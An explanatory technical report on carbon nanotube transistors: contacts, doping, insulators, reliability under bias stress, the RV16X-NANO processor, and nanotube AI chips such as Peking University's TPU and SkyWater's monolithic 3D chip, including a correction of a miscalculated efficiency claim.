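Palladium has a work function of about 5.1 electronvolts, so holes entering the nanotube meet almost no barrier and electrons meet one of 0.8 electronvolts, which makes palladium excellent for p-type transistors. Scandium, at about 3.3 electronvolts, lets electrons in freely and blocks holes, but metals that give up electrons easily also oxidize easily.

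### Why n-type transistors are harder

Silicon manufacturers make n-type regions by replacing a few silicon atoms with atoms that have an extra electron, but replacing atoms in a nanotube damages the carbon lattice, so electrons scatter more. In air, oxygen and water on the tubes and contacts also make holes the main charge carriers, so an untreated nanotube transistor is p-type. Manufacturers have to counteract this effect to make the n-type transistors that a CMOS circuit also needs.

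Scandium contacts work well on single tubes, but the metal oxidises, and the Peking University group found that this became a serious obstacle as the contacts got shorter. Such metals also failed at first on aligned arrays, where only p-type transistors had performed well. *Complementary Transistors Based on Aligned Semiconducting Carbon Nanotube Arrays* describes an effort to find and correct the cause. Other groups coated the tubes with electron-donating molecules, but many of these coatings are unstable in air or contain salts that chip factories ban.

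Manufacturers would prefer a solid coating made from materials they already use. Lau covered the tubes with hafnium oxide containing extra hafnium, which donates electrons to them. Atomic layer deposition, the usual way to grow this oxide, alternates short pulses of a hafnium compound and water to build up the film a layer at a time. Lau began with 50 pulses of the hafnium compound and no water, which left more than 52% hafnium next to the tubes, compared with about 38% in the rest of the film. The n-type current rose about 500-fold and the p-type current fell by a factor of more than 2,500.

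The coating also made titanium usable as an n-type contact. Titanium is far less reactive than scandium and common in chip factories. In a comparison of 20 transistors of each type, the average on-currents differed by less than 6%.

Lau's coating covers the whole channel. *Complementary carbon nanotube metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistors* (Zhang, Passlack and colleagues, 2023), from TSMC and the University of California, San Diego, describes transistors doped only in the extensions, the short stretches of tube between the gate and the contacts. Silicon nitride directly on the tubes supplied electrons and made the transistor n-type. In the p-type version, the nitride lay on top of aluminium oxide, and electric charge at their boundary attracted holes. Both versions had palladium contacts, and their threshold voltages were well matched at 0.29 and −0.25 volts.

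Extra gates beneath the extensions could have the same effect, but Zhang, Passlack and colleagues calculate that these gates would add unwanted capacitance equal to 78% of the channel's. That would cancel much of the benefit of using nanotubes.

These transistors were slow because their gates were 1 micrometre long and their tubes were unaligned. They carried about 10 microamperes across a width of 150 micrometres, which is thousands of times less per micrometre than a fast logic chip needs. But the team was testing a manufacturing method, and argued that a record current in one device is little evidence of whether a factory could make billions of them.

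TSMC has since applied extension doping to dense aligned arrays. In a 2024 result included in TSMC's *Logic*, a collection of research abstracts, n-type and p-type transistors with 100-nanometre gates both carried more than 300 microamperes per micrometre at 1 volt. The n-type transistors were the best so far on such arrays, but their current was less than a quarter of the 1,330 microamperes that Lee and colleagues targeted, and the voltage was higher than in a modern chip. Stanford University reports matched transistors made with a dopant suitable for factories, but says the move from laboratory to factory is still to come.

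In 2026 another Peking University team built the first CFET circuits made entirely from nanotubes, with n-type transistors on top of p-type ones and no added dopants. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports an inverter that worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1.0 volts. The largest logic circuit it mentions is a ring of five inverters, with only ten transistors. This is good evidence that the two types can match, but it doesn't show that they match across a wafer.

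### Growing an insulator on an inert surface

Atomic layer deposition needs places where the first molecules can attach. A silicon surface has unused chemical bonds for this, but every atom in a perfect nanotube has already formed all its bonds. The insulator therefore grows as separate beads, and the gate metal may touch the bare tube between them.

Researchers can first coat the tube with a thin layer that the insulator will stick to. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe treating the tube with nitrogen dioxide, which settles on it without breaking its bonds. Another method is to deposit yttrium metal and let it oxidise. Zhang, Passlack and colleagues grew 1.5 nanometres of aluminium oxide at low temperature, then added a second layer by the standard process. They report that this can produce an insulator equivalent to 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide. That is slightly thinner than the 0.8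 nanometres in the silicon structure that Mansoori and colleagues modelled, so thickness is no longer the main concern.

The boundary between tube and insulator still contains defects that trap charge. When the gate voltage changes, some of the charge it attracts fills these traps instead of carrying current, which worsens the swing. Near the edges of the band gap, Zhang, Passlack and colleagues measured one to three traps per electronvolt for each nanometre of tube. A 12-nanometre length would have one to four traps within 0.1 electronvolts of the edge. With so few traps, a difference of one or two between transistors could noticeably change the threshold voltage.

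Better insulators greatly improve nanotube transistors. Semiconductor Digest attributes the performance of Peking University's 2024 transistor mainly to a cleaner boundary between the tubes and the insulator. The transistor's current rose by up to 3.7 milliamperes per micrometre for each volt added to the gate, more than in any flat silicon transistor.

A simpler solution is to build the gate first. The tubes then go on top of the metal and insulator, and no insulator has to grow on them before the transistor will work. The largest nanotube processor so far used gates underneath the tubes. But a gate built this way acts on the tubes from only one side, while the designs with the largest projected advantage over silicon have gates all around each tube.

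### The RV16X-NANO processor

The first nanotube computer, built in 2013, had 178 transistors, all p-type, and could run only one instruction, on one bit of data at a time. In 2019 a group at MIT presented RV16X-NANO, a working processor with 14,702 nanotube transistors, both p-type and n-type. It handled 16 bits at a time and ran all 31 instructions of a version of RISC-V, an open standard also used in commercial chips.

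The group made the chips on 150-millimetre wafers in more than 100 steps. It submerged each wafer in a commercial nanotube solution with a purity of about 99.99%, which left 40 to 60 unaligned tubes per micrometre. Some tubes landed in thick bundles. To remove the bundles, the group coated the wafer with a polymer, baked it at about 200 °C and shook it with ultrasound in a solvent. The baked polymer left a very thin layer of carbon that held single tubes in place while the bundles came off. This cut the number of bundles by a factor of more than 250.

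The p-type transistors were then given platinum contacts, and the n-type ones were given titanium contacts with the hafnium-rich coating. All 10,400 logic gates on a test chip worked, though a gate's output only had to cover more than 70% of the supply voltage to count as working. Metallic tubes made a few outputs clearly weaker.

The processor contained more than 10 million tubes, so at 99.99% purity about 1,000 of them would have been metallic. The group handled them with a design method called DREAM ("designing resiliency against metallic CNTs"). It relies on the fact that some pairs of logic gates tolerate a metallic tube much better than others.

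A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Two p-type transistors in parallel connect its output to the supply, and two n-type transistors in series connect it to ground. When the output should be low, metallic tubes in the p-type transistors pull it up, and the n-type pair is relatively weak at pulling it down, so the low signal is slightly too high.

A NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, has the opposite arrangement to a NAND gate. Its n-type side is stronger, so it switches at a lower input voltage and may read that raised signal as a 1. Another NAND gate switches at a higher voltage and reads the signal correctly. A NAND gate can therefore safely feed another NAND gate in some cases where it could not safely feed a NOR gate.

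DREAM calculates the worst noise margin for every possible pair of logic gates and excludes the vulnerable pairs. The design software then builds the same functions from the remaining gates. For RV16X-NANO, the group allowed 23 of the 63 cells in its library.

To test the principle, the researchers measured 2,000 transistors and calculated how a million pairs of gates made from them would behave. More than 99.99% of the pairs with two gates of the same kind had a positive noise margin, compared with about 97% of those in which a NAND gate fed a NOR gate. In simulations of a 7-nanometre design, DREAM lowered the purity needed for one million gates from 99.999999% to 99.99%. It increased energy use by up to 10%, delay by 10% and area by 20%.

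DREAM makes commercial nanotubes good enough for small and medium-sized circuits, but probably not for a large AI chip. The 99% chance of success applies to one million gates. It falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for 100 million gates, and is practically zero for 25 billion gates (about 100 billion transistors). Missing a noise margin does not always cause an error, and designers could add spare circuits, but they would still want purer tubes. DREAM also leaves the metallic tubes in place, so they continue to leak current.

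RV16X-NANO was built to test manufacturing methods and succeeded at that, but it was slow and inefficient. The test equipment limited it to 10 kilohertz, and the group's model gave a maximum of 1.19 megahertz, about 2,500 times slower than a 3-gigahertz silicon processor. It needed 1.8 volts and drew 969 microwatts, mostly as leakage. That is about 66 nanowatts per transistor, and at that rate 100 billion transistors would draw 6,600 watts. Lau expects better contacts and insulators and denser, aligned tubes to increase the speed.

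### The move to commercial factories

In 2020, members of the same MIT group moved nanotube production to two American factories, one belonging to the chipmaker Analog Devices and the other to SkyWater Technology, which makes chips for other companies. The factories used their existing silicon equipment and 200-millimetre wafers. The MIT News article *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor* describes two obstacles the group had to overcome before the move.

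One difficulty was the time needed to deposit nanotubes on a wafer. In the laboratory, a wafer could sit in the nanotube solution for 48 hours, which would be far too slow for a factory. Researchers cut this to 150 seconds by taking the wafer out and drying it at intervals, which made the tubes stick much faster. In a second method, they let a small amount of solution evaporate slowly on the wafer, so that it became more concentrated and left more tubes behind.

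The other obstacle was metal contamination. Nanotubes grow from metals such as iron and nickel, and traces of these metals can ruin silicon chips processed in the same machines. Both factories required the nanotube solutions to meet their contamination limits before accepting them.

Neither deposition method aligns the tubes. Mindy Bishop, who led the study, compared the result to cooked spaghetti, but she and her colleagues concluded that such transistors could still outperform silicon ones. That seems doubtful for the fastest chips, since the highest measured currents all come from aligned arrays. Unaligned tubes are more promising where silicon transistors cannot be built, such as in extra layers on top of a finished chip. SkyWater later used nanotubes this way in a 3D chip.

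### How far each step has come

No step has reached volume production for advanced logic. The table treats a commercial factory running full wafers as pilot scale.

| Step | Scale reached | What a large AI chip still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Pilot, with 99.99% purity available commercially | Higher purity and a way to verify it |
| Depositing unaligned tubes | Pilot, on 200 mm wafers | Alignment |
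| Dense, aligned arrays | Laboratory, on 10 cm wafers | Even spacing, fewer crossings, larger wafers |
| Contacts about 10 nm long | Laboratory, on single tubes | The same resistance across whole arrays |
| Matched n-type and p-type transistors | Laboratory, in a full processor with unaligned tubes | Several times more current at a lower voltage |
| Insulator grown on the tubes | Laboratory | Fewer traps and gates all around the tube |

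Pilot production has so far used the easier version of the technology, in which the tubes are unaligned and the gates sit beneath them. The 2020 alignment work used a 100-millimetre wafer, which has one-ninth the area of the 300-millimetre wafers used in the leading silicon factories. Contacts and n-type doping have improved steadily, and TSMC's involvement makes further progress likely. Purity and spacing are harder, because a method that works for 99.99% of tubes still leaves millions of faulty transistors on a large chip.

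## Do carbon nanotube transistors stay stable in use?

Published tests suggest that nanotube transistors are not yet stable enough for a logic chip. Their threshold voltage shifts when moisture from the air reaches the tubes and when the gate stays on. A silicon nitride coating now prevents most of the drift in air, but the shift caused by the gate voltage is much further from being solved. In the most detailed test so far, the shift under a constant voltage exceeded a typical limit in about a tenth of a second, although the conditions were harsher than normal use.

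### How much shift a chip can tolerate

Chips are commonly designed to last ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds. They may spend much of that time at 85 °C or more, and the threshold voltage of their transistors can shift only slightly before the chips run too slowly or leak too much current.

Suppose an n-type transistor has a supply of 0.7 volts and a threshold of 0.26 volts, an example value from *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025). When the transistor is on, its gate voltage exceeds the threshold by 0.44 volts, and the current is roughly proportional to this margin. If the threshold rises by 100 millivolts, the transistor loses about 23% of its on-current, and the chip may become too slow for its clock speed. If the threshold falls by 100 millivolts, leakage increases at least 46-fold.

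Silicon transistors age too. *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (2009) gives shifts of 50 to 100 millivolts in p-type silicon transistors over months to years at 100 to 150 °C. Therefore, 100 millivolts is also a reasonable limit for nanotubes.

### How trapped charge moves the threshold

The defects that trap charge lie inside the gate insulator as well as on its boundary with the channel. The charge they hold adds to the gate's electric field or works against it, which shifts the threshold by

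ΔV = q × N / C

where N is the number of trapped charges per unit area and C is the gate capacitance per unit area. With an insulator equivalent to 2.13 nanometres of silicon dioxide, one charge for every 100 square nanometres is enough to shift the threshold by 100 millivolts.

Traps in the insulator can take anywhere from nanoseconds to years to fill or empty, so they cause several kinds of instability. If they fill while an engineer sweeps the gate voltage up and down, the transistor switches at a different voltage on the way back, which is called hysteresis. If they fill slowly while the gate stays at one voltage, the threshold voltage drifts, which is called bias temperature instability (BTI). The traps can empty again when the voltage is off. *Reduction of Hysteresis for Carbon Nanotube Mobility Measurements Using Pulsed Characterization* (2009) found that longer rests between gate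 pulses reduced hysteresis.

Traps that respond immediately also worsen the subthreshold swing. In *Non-ideal subthreshold swing in aligned carbon nanotube transistors*, Sawant, Lara and colleagues (2025) simulated the dense Peking University array, which had a swing of 178 millivolts per decade. Misaligned or unevenly spaced tubes could worsen the swing by at most 12%. Adding traps that filled as the gate voltage changed reproduced the measured value, and only traps within about 0.4 nanometres of a tube had much effect. For a transistor with a 10-nanometre channel, it might therefore be enough to remove a few traps per tube.

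### Drift in air

Water makes hysteresis much worse. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis-Induced Performance Variations and Interfacial Charge Trapping Characteristics*, tested transistors made from a sparse network of nanotubes on 300 nanometres of silicon dioxide. In air, a typical device's threshold voltage differed by 14.5 volts between upward and downward sweeps of the gate voltage. After two days in a vacuum, the difference had fallen to 8 volts. Adding water vapour raised it to 16 volts, while adding oxygen raised it only to 9.7.

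These voltages are large because the insulator was very thick. The same trapped charge on a 2.13-nanometre insulator would cause a shift of roughly 0.1 volts, which would still use up the whole allowance. Removing the water doesn't entirely solve the problem. After ten hours at 200 °C in a vacuum, another chip still had 5.6 volts of hysteresis, which the team attributes to traps where the tubes meet the insulator.

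A coating can keep the water out. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that about 10 nanometres of aluminium oxide reduces hysteresis from 0.2–0.5 volts to less than 0.05 volts. But they measured this over short periods, and aluminium oxide protects much less over several months.

The best evidence on stability comes from Yu, Srimani and Shulaker (2025), in *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors*. They tested p-type transistors that a commercial factory had made on 200-millimetre wafers, with gates beneath unaligned tubes. After 90 days in air, the threshold voltage of transistors coated with aluminium oxide and silicon oxide had shifted by a median of about 450 millivolts. With 50 nanometres of silicon nitride between the two oxides, the median shift was 54 millivolts. Each median comes from 60 transistors.

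This is a large improvement, and the factory can deposit the nitride at 400 °C, which suits transistors built on top of a finished silicon chip. But the 54-millivolt drift is more than half of a 100-millivolt allowance, and ten years is about 40 times as long as the 90-day test. The drift may level off, and packaging would slow it further, but the test can't establish either.

### Drift under a gate voltage

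The coating let Yu and colleagues measure BTI with little interference from the air. They held the gate at a negative voltage, which switches a p-type transistor on, and interrupted the voltage for about a millisecond at a time to read the current. The readings have to be quick because traps start to empty as soon as the voltage is removed. Some earlier nanotube studies measured more slowly and so underestimated the shift.

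At −1.2 volts and 125 °C, the threshold shifted by 100 millivolts in about 0.1 seconds. The transistors lasted more than 100 times as long when the team pulsed the gate so that it was on half the time, and more than 10,000 times as long when it was on a fifth of the time (a 20% duty cycle). These times count only the periods under voltage. The table compares them with the time under voltage in ten years of use.

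| Duty cycle | Time under voltage before a 100 mV shift | Time under voltage in ten years | Required improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (constant) | About 0.1 s | 3.2 × 10⁸ s | About 3 billion-fold |
| 50% | More than 10 s | 1.6 × 10⁸ s | Up to 16 million-fold |
| 20% | More than 1,000 s | 6.3 × 10⁷ s | Up to 63,000-fold |

At a 20% duty cycle, 1,000 seconds of active time is about 83 minutes of operation, including the rests. Replacing AI chips after five years would only halve the gap.

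The gap looks smaller when measured in millivolts, because the shift slows down as the traps fill. Engineers usually model it as

ΔV ∝ Fᵐ × tᵅ

where F is the electric field in the insulator, t is the time under voltage, and m and α come from fitting the data. If α were 0.2, for example, the shift would grow only ninefold over a period 63,000 times as long. A ninefold reduction in the shift would then be enough for ten years at a 20% duty cycle.

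Lower voltage could provide part of that reduction. Modern chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Yu and colleagues found that the shift was roughly proportional to the field above 2 million volts per centimetre. But fast transistors also need thinner insulators, which strengthen the field. With a threshold of 0.26 volts, a 0.7-volt supply and an insulator equivalent to 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide, the field would be 7.3 million volts per centimetre, compared with 4.4 million in the 1.2-volt test at the same threshold. Each trapped charge shifts the threshold less when the insulator is thin, so the stronger field doesn't cancel the benefit of a lower voltage, but the 1.2-volt test is less extreme than its voltage suggests.

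The rest of the reduction would have to come from removing traps. Yu and colleagues estimate that their transistors have about 10¹³ traps per square centimetre per electronvolt, roughly 1,000 times as many as a good silicon surface. Peking University's best arrays have far fewer. In *Interface States in Gate Stack of Carbon Nanotube Array Transistors*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) report 6.1 × 10¹¹, a record at the time, and consider a density below 10¹¹ necessary for the energy efficiency expected of nanotubes. *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices* reports 5.7 × 10¹¹ and attributes it to a water treatment before the insulator was grown. In *Boosting carbon nanotube transistors through γ-ray irradiation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also attribute leakage and poor gate control to imperfections at this boundary, and treat the transistors with gamma rays.

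The Peking University arrays thus have about 16 times fewer traps at the boundary than the factory's transistors. If traps inside the insulator fell by the same factor, a ninefold reduction in the shift would be realistic. But having fewer boundary traps does not guarantee that reduction, because much of the slow drift probably comes from traps deeper in the insulator. Someone would have to run the same stress test on the Peking University arrays to find out.

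### Does pulsing represent real use?

Yu and colleagues regard constant stress as a conservative test, since gates in a working circuit keep switching. Their data fit a model, first developed for silicon, in which the shift after a fixed time under voltage is

ΔV = A × log(1 + B × D / (1 − D))

Here D is the duty cycle, and A and B are constants. The ratio D / (1 − D) is the time under voltage divided by the time at rest. It is 1 at a 50% duty cycle and 0.25 at 20%, whatever the clock speed. The team saw no difference between 1 kilohertz and 10 megahertz, which is consistent with this. AI chips run at more than 1 gigahertz, over 100 times faster than 10 megahertz, so the result still needs to be confirmed at those speeds.

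Constant stress is too severe a test for most logic, but 20% is optimistic as a general figure. A p-type transistor in an inverter is on whenever its input is 0, which is half the time if the data are random. In an SRAM cell, one p-type transistor stays on for as long as the bit stays the same. If an AI accelerator keeps the same weights in SRAM for an hour, the gates of those transistors are under constant voltage for the whole hour. Memory could therefore fail well before the arithmetic units, particularly because SRAM needs closely matched transistors.

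Liu, Lai and colleagues suggest that slow traps hardly matter for high-speed logic. They fitted the decay in their transistors' current with time constants of about 10 to 20 seconds, 200 to 250 seconds and 1,800 seconds, all far longer than a clock cycle. Such traps would not disturb a single operation, but the pulsed tests show that they could still fill gradually over billions of cycles.

In silicon, heat increases the shift, so engineers use high temperatures to simulate years of ageing in a short test. In the nanotube transistors, however, the shift after about 1,000 seconds was no larger at 125 °C than at room temperature. Heat made the shift peak sooner and then take longer to fade. This is encouraging for chips that run hot, but it means that a short test at high temperature may not predict how a nanotube transistor behaves after ten years.

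The behaviour also depends on the insulator. The threshold voltage shifted in the negative direction in the factory-made transistors, but *Negative Bias Temperature Instability in Top-Gated Carbon Nanotube Thin Film Transistors* reports a positive, quickly reversible shift with yttrium oxide as the insulator. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, no factory has calibrated an ageing model for nanotube transistors as silicon manufacturers do for theirs. Without such a model, designers cannot calculate how much safety margin a circuit needs.

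### N-type transistors

Yu and colleagues tested only p-type transistors, but a CMOS chip also needs n-type transistors that are equally stable. Contacts that oxidise easily are an additional weakness in n-type transistors. Shahrjerdi, Franklin and colleagues identified oxidation and sensitivity to how the metal was deposited as the main causes of low yield and large variation. Depositing erbium at a high rate improved the yield considerably. The MIT group's titanium contacts should be less vulnerable.

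The coating may be a bigger problem. *Passivation effect on gate-bias stress instability of carbon nanotube thin film transistors* found that a hafnium oxide coating failed to reduce the threshold shift under positive gate voltage, which is what turns on an n-type transistor. Aluminium oxide worked best, but the MIT group could not simply switch to it, because their n-type transistors depend on a hafnium-rich oxide to supply their electrons. That oxide differs in composition from an ordinary coating, so the older result is a reason for concern but does not show how the MIT transistors age.

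### Breakdown and burnout

A gate insulator can also fail completely. Under a strong field, new defects form in it over time until they connect into a conducting path between the gate and the channel. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* recommends measuring how widely breakdown voltage varies across many capacitors with different areas and insulator thicknesses. The same approach would suit nanotubes.

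The variation matters because a chip contains so many transistors. Failure times often follow a Weibull distribution, in which the first failure among n transistors comes about n^(1/β) times sooner than a typical one, and a smaller β means a wider spread. With a β of 2, the first failure among 100 billion transistors would come about 320,000 times sooner than a typical one. An insulator grown directly on nanotubes may have thin spots that fail early. Putting the gate underneath the tubes avoids this risk. Yu and colleagues' stress tests measured threshold shifts, not breakdown, so they don't show how long the insulator would last.

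Burnout from too much current seems a smaller risk. In the laboratory, a 10-nanometre length of tube has carried 70 microamperes, several times the roughly 10 microamperes a logic transistor would need. Heat can still destroy a nanotube transistor if it cannot escape easily. *Flexible radiofrequency carbon nanotube transistors operating at frequencies above 100 GHz* (2025) reports a maximum of 7 milliwatts before electrical breakdown for a transistor on plastic, which conducts heat poorly. A 700-watt chip with 100 billion transistors averages 7 nanowatts per transistor, a million times less. The comparison is not direct, because the radio transistors are much larger than logic transistors, but the margin is wide. Heat from the whole chip is more likely to cause problems than heat from a single tube.

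### Differences between transistors

Even if the average transistor aged slowly enough, the worst ones could still make a chip fail. The 54-millivolt drift reported by Yu and colleagues is a median, so half of their 60 transistors drifted further. A sample of 60 also gives little information about the worst transistor in a billion. Liu, Lai and colleagues' 25 transistors already varied in on-current from 1.6 to 5.2 microamperes before any long stress test.

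As transistors shrink, ageing will probably vary more from one to the next. In a transistor 12 nanometres long and 20 wide, with an insulator equivalent to 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide, about nine trapped charges would be enough to shift the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts. If charges were trapped at random, the number in transistors with identical histories would typically vary by about three, and the threshold voltage by about 35 millivolts. The factory's transistors had channels 120 nanometres long, so much of this variation averages out in their results.

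## What do the nanotube chips built for AI show?

Researchers have used nanotubes in AI chips in two ways. Peking University's tensor processor does its arithmetic with nanotube transistors, as it would have to if nanotubes were to replace silicon. It works, but it is far too small to compete with a commercial chip. A chip from SkyWater's factory does its arithmetic in silicon and uses nanotubes in a layer above to help read a memory. In hardware tests it was about four times as fast as a comparable flat design, so the evidence is better for adding nanotubes to silicon than for replacing silicon with them. The much larger gains reported for these chips come from simulations and projections, and in one case from a calculation error.

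### Peking University's tensor processor

In July 2024, researchers at Peking University presented the first tensor processing unit (TPU) made from nanotubes. The university's *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips* (2024) describes a chip with 3,000 nanotube transistors, about a fifth as many as the RV16X-NANO processor of 2019.

The transistors form a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that Google also uses in its TPUs. On each clock cycle, a unit receives one number from the unit to its left and one from the unit above. In the simplest version, it adds their product to its running total, then passes the first number to the right and the second down.

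The chip therefore has to read each number from memory only once. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, so fetching both numbers every time would take 2n³ reads. A grid n units wide needs only 2n². Google's first TPU had a grid 256 units wide, which could cut reads by a factor of up to 256. The nanotube chip's 3,000 transistors are enough for only a few units, so the reduction is much smaller. The reduction comes from the layout and would be the same in silicon.

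The units multiply 2-bit integers, which can take only four values. Multiplying two of them requires four one-bit products, compared with 64 for the 8-bit numbers common in commercial accelerators. In a test with a five-layer neural network, the chip recognised 88% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Guessing would get 10% right, and good networks have exceeded 99% since the late 1990s. The low precision probably explains part of the gap between the chip and those networks. The result is good evidence that the circuits calculate correctly, but the task is easy for any modern silicon chip.

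The chip consumes only 295 microwatts, mainly because it has so few transistors. It uses 98 nanowatts per transistor, compared with 66 in RV16X-NANO and about 7 in a large AI chip.

### Was it 1,700 times as efficient as Google's chip?

Early press coverage said the nanotube TPU was nearly 1,700 times as energy-efficient as Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running AI in devices such as cameras. Loosley (2024), in *Carbon-based transistors instead of silicon*, preserves the original wording of the article, which gave the nanotube chip's power as 295 microwatts and its efficiency as "1 trillion operations per watt". The article gave the Edge TPU's speed as 4 trillion operations per second and its power as 2 watts.

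The claim seems to come from treating the nanotube chip's efficiency as its speed. Dividing 1 trillion operations per second by 295 microwatts, and then comparing the result with the Edge TPU, gives almost exactly the published ratio:

1 trillion ÷ 0.000295 W ≈ 3,390 trillion operations per second per watt

3,390 ÷ 2 ≈ 1,695

But the figure of 1 trillion was already per watt, so this calculation divides by the power twice. Google's *Coral technology* gives the Edge TPU's efficiency as 2 trillion operations per second per watt, so the nanotube design is half as efficient as Google's chip. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* now carries an editor's note that withdraws the comparison as a calculation error.

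Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists claim carbon nanotube transistor breakthrough* attributes the figure of 1 trillion to a simulation of a larger, 8-bit TPU made with 180-nanometre technology, not to the chip that the researchers built. If the real chip were that efficient, it could perform 295 million operations per second on its 295 microwatts, about 14,000 times fewer than the Edge TPU performs.

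In simulation, the design comes within a factor of two of a commercial chip. That would be impressive for 180-nanometre technology, which dates from around 1999 and uses much more energy per operation than newer processes. Finding out how much of the result is due to nanotubes would require a comparison with a silicon version of the design, also made at 180 nanometres. Zhang Zhiyong, one of the researchers, says nanotube transistors have a tenfold advantage over commercial silicon in speed and power consumption. That may be true of individual transistors, but the processor does not demonstrate it.

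### The memory bottleneck

A better transistor would not help an AI chip much while it was waiting for data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to a first approximation the chip has to read all the weights for each token. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes and perform 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the specifications of Nvidia's B200 from 2024. Reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes only 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

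Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so the chip can use each weight for all of them. However, the chip also stores intermediate results for each user's text and has to read those separately.

Moving data also takes energy. Yu (2024), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, writes that data-intensive computing systems use most of their energy to move data between the processor and memory on other chips. Engineers call the whole problem the memory bottleneck or the memory wall.

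One remedy is to put memory above the processor and connect the two with many short vertical wires. Manufacturers already stack finished chips, but Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* describes the connections between such chips as coarse and sparse. In monolithic 3D integration, manufacturers instead build each layer directly on the last, which allows much finer connections.

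Heat makes it difficult to stack layers of silicon logic. Making one layer can require temperatures of up to 1,000 °C, enough to destroy the layer beneath it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article republished by StatNano (2019). Nanotube transistors can be made below 450 °C because the tubes are grown elsewhere before the manufacturer puts them on the wafer.

### DARPA's 3DSoC programme

In 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA announced Three Dimensional Monolithic System-on-a-Chip (3DSoC), a programme to turn this idea into a factory process. In July 2018 it chose a team from Stanford, MIT and SkyWater and another at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to its *Research Teams Selected to Uncover Novel Materials and Approaches to Circuit Integration* (2018). SkyWater puts the programme's funding at $61 million.

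A 3D chip made with 90-nanometre technology, which was last cutting-edge in 2004, was meant to perform up to 50 times as well as a flat chip made with newer 7-nanometre technology and using the same power.

According to StatNano, DARPA wanted the process to be able to make chips with 50 million logic gates and 4 gigabytes of non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, by the end of the three-and-a-half-year programme. The chips should have 9 million connections between layers per square millimetre, about a third of a micrometre apart. These connections should carry 50 terabits per second and use less than 2 picojoules per bit, or under 100 watts at full speed.

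Such a chip could hold a small language model with 4 billion one-byte weights and read all of them in 0.64 milliseconds. A model with a trillion weights would need 250 of these chips. The bandwidth target of 6.25 trillion bytes per second was ambitious in 2018, but it is slightly less than the B200 gets from conventional memory stacked beside the processor.

In July 2019, Max Shulaker of MIT showed the first wafer from SkyWater, with one layer of nanotube transistors and one of memory. A second phase began in 2020 and focused on yield, quality, performance and density, according to I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* (2020). In December 2025, nearly four years after the programme was due to end, the team presented a chip with complete memory arrays and logic.

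### How the SkyWater chip works

Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT designed the 2025 chip with SkyWater, which made it on 200-millimetre wafers using its 90- and 130-nanometre technology. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) gives 415 °C as the maximum temperature for the layers above the silicon, which is close to the usual limit for this stage of manufacturing.

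The memory is resistive RAM (RRAM), in which each cell stores a bit as the high or low electrical resistance of a thin film. Each cell has an access transistor, which connects it to the rest of the circuit when the chip reads or writes it. These transistors are normally made of silicon, so the memory takes up space on the silicon even though the films sit among the wires above.

In the new chip, the access transistors are made from nanotubes and sit above the silicon with the memory. This leaves room underneath for more sense amplifiers, the circuits that detect whether a cell's resistance is high or low, so the chip can read more bits at once.

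The nanotubes only had to perform as well as old silicon transistors for this to work. Yu compared memory built with each kind of access transistor on the same wafers. The nanotube version matched the silicon one in read power, write energy, speed, endurance and how long it kept its data. The advantage of the nanotube transistors therefore comes from where they can be built.

Reading a memory also stresses nanotube transistors less than logic would. If a memory has 512 rows and the chip reads one row at a time, each access transistor is on about 0.2% of the time, so the threshold-voltage drift that makes nanotubes unsuitable for logic should be much slower.

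### Measured, simulated and projected gains

Reports on the chip mention gains from 4 to 1,000 times. Tom's Hardware's *First truly 3D chip fabbed at US foundry* separates the hardware tests from the simulations, and Yu's thesis adds an earlier projection for the same technology:

| Reported gain | What it applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the read bandwidth and throughput | The prototype, compared with a flat silicon and RRAM design of the same area and latency | Hardware tests |
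| More than 5 times better energy-delay product | 3D designs with the same area and memory capacity as a flat one | Projection |
| Up to 12 times the performance | Taller stacks running AI workloads | Simulation |
| 100 to 1,000 times better energy-delay product | Future chips | Projection |

The fourfold gain is the most reliable figure, but the flat design in that comparison uses the same older technology. A fourfold gain over a 90- or 130-nanometre design falls far short of DARPA's goal of a 50-fold gain over a flat 7-nanometre chip, which has far denser logic and uses much less energy for each operation.

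The simulated workloads included some derived from Meta's LLaMA language model, so they are relevant to current AI. But the twelvefold gain requires more layers of memory and logic than the prototype has, and each extra layer of logic produces heat. Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovations in 3D integration* explains that the usual insulating materials between the wires trap this heat, which limits the number of layers that can work reliably. The Carnegie Mellon group is looking for insulators that conduct heat better. Supplying power to all the layers is also a problem.

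If the largest projected improvement were split evenly between energy and time, a factor of 100 would mean 10 times less energy per operation, and a factor of 1,000 would mean about 32 times less. Even a tenfold reduction would be a huge advance in FLOP per joule, but it is about 20 times the gain that Yu projected for designs much closer to the present chip, so it should count as a research goal for now.

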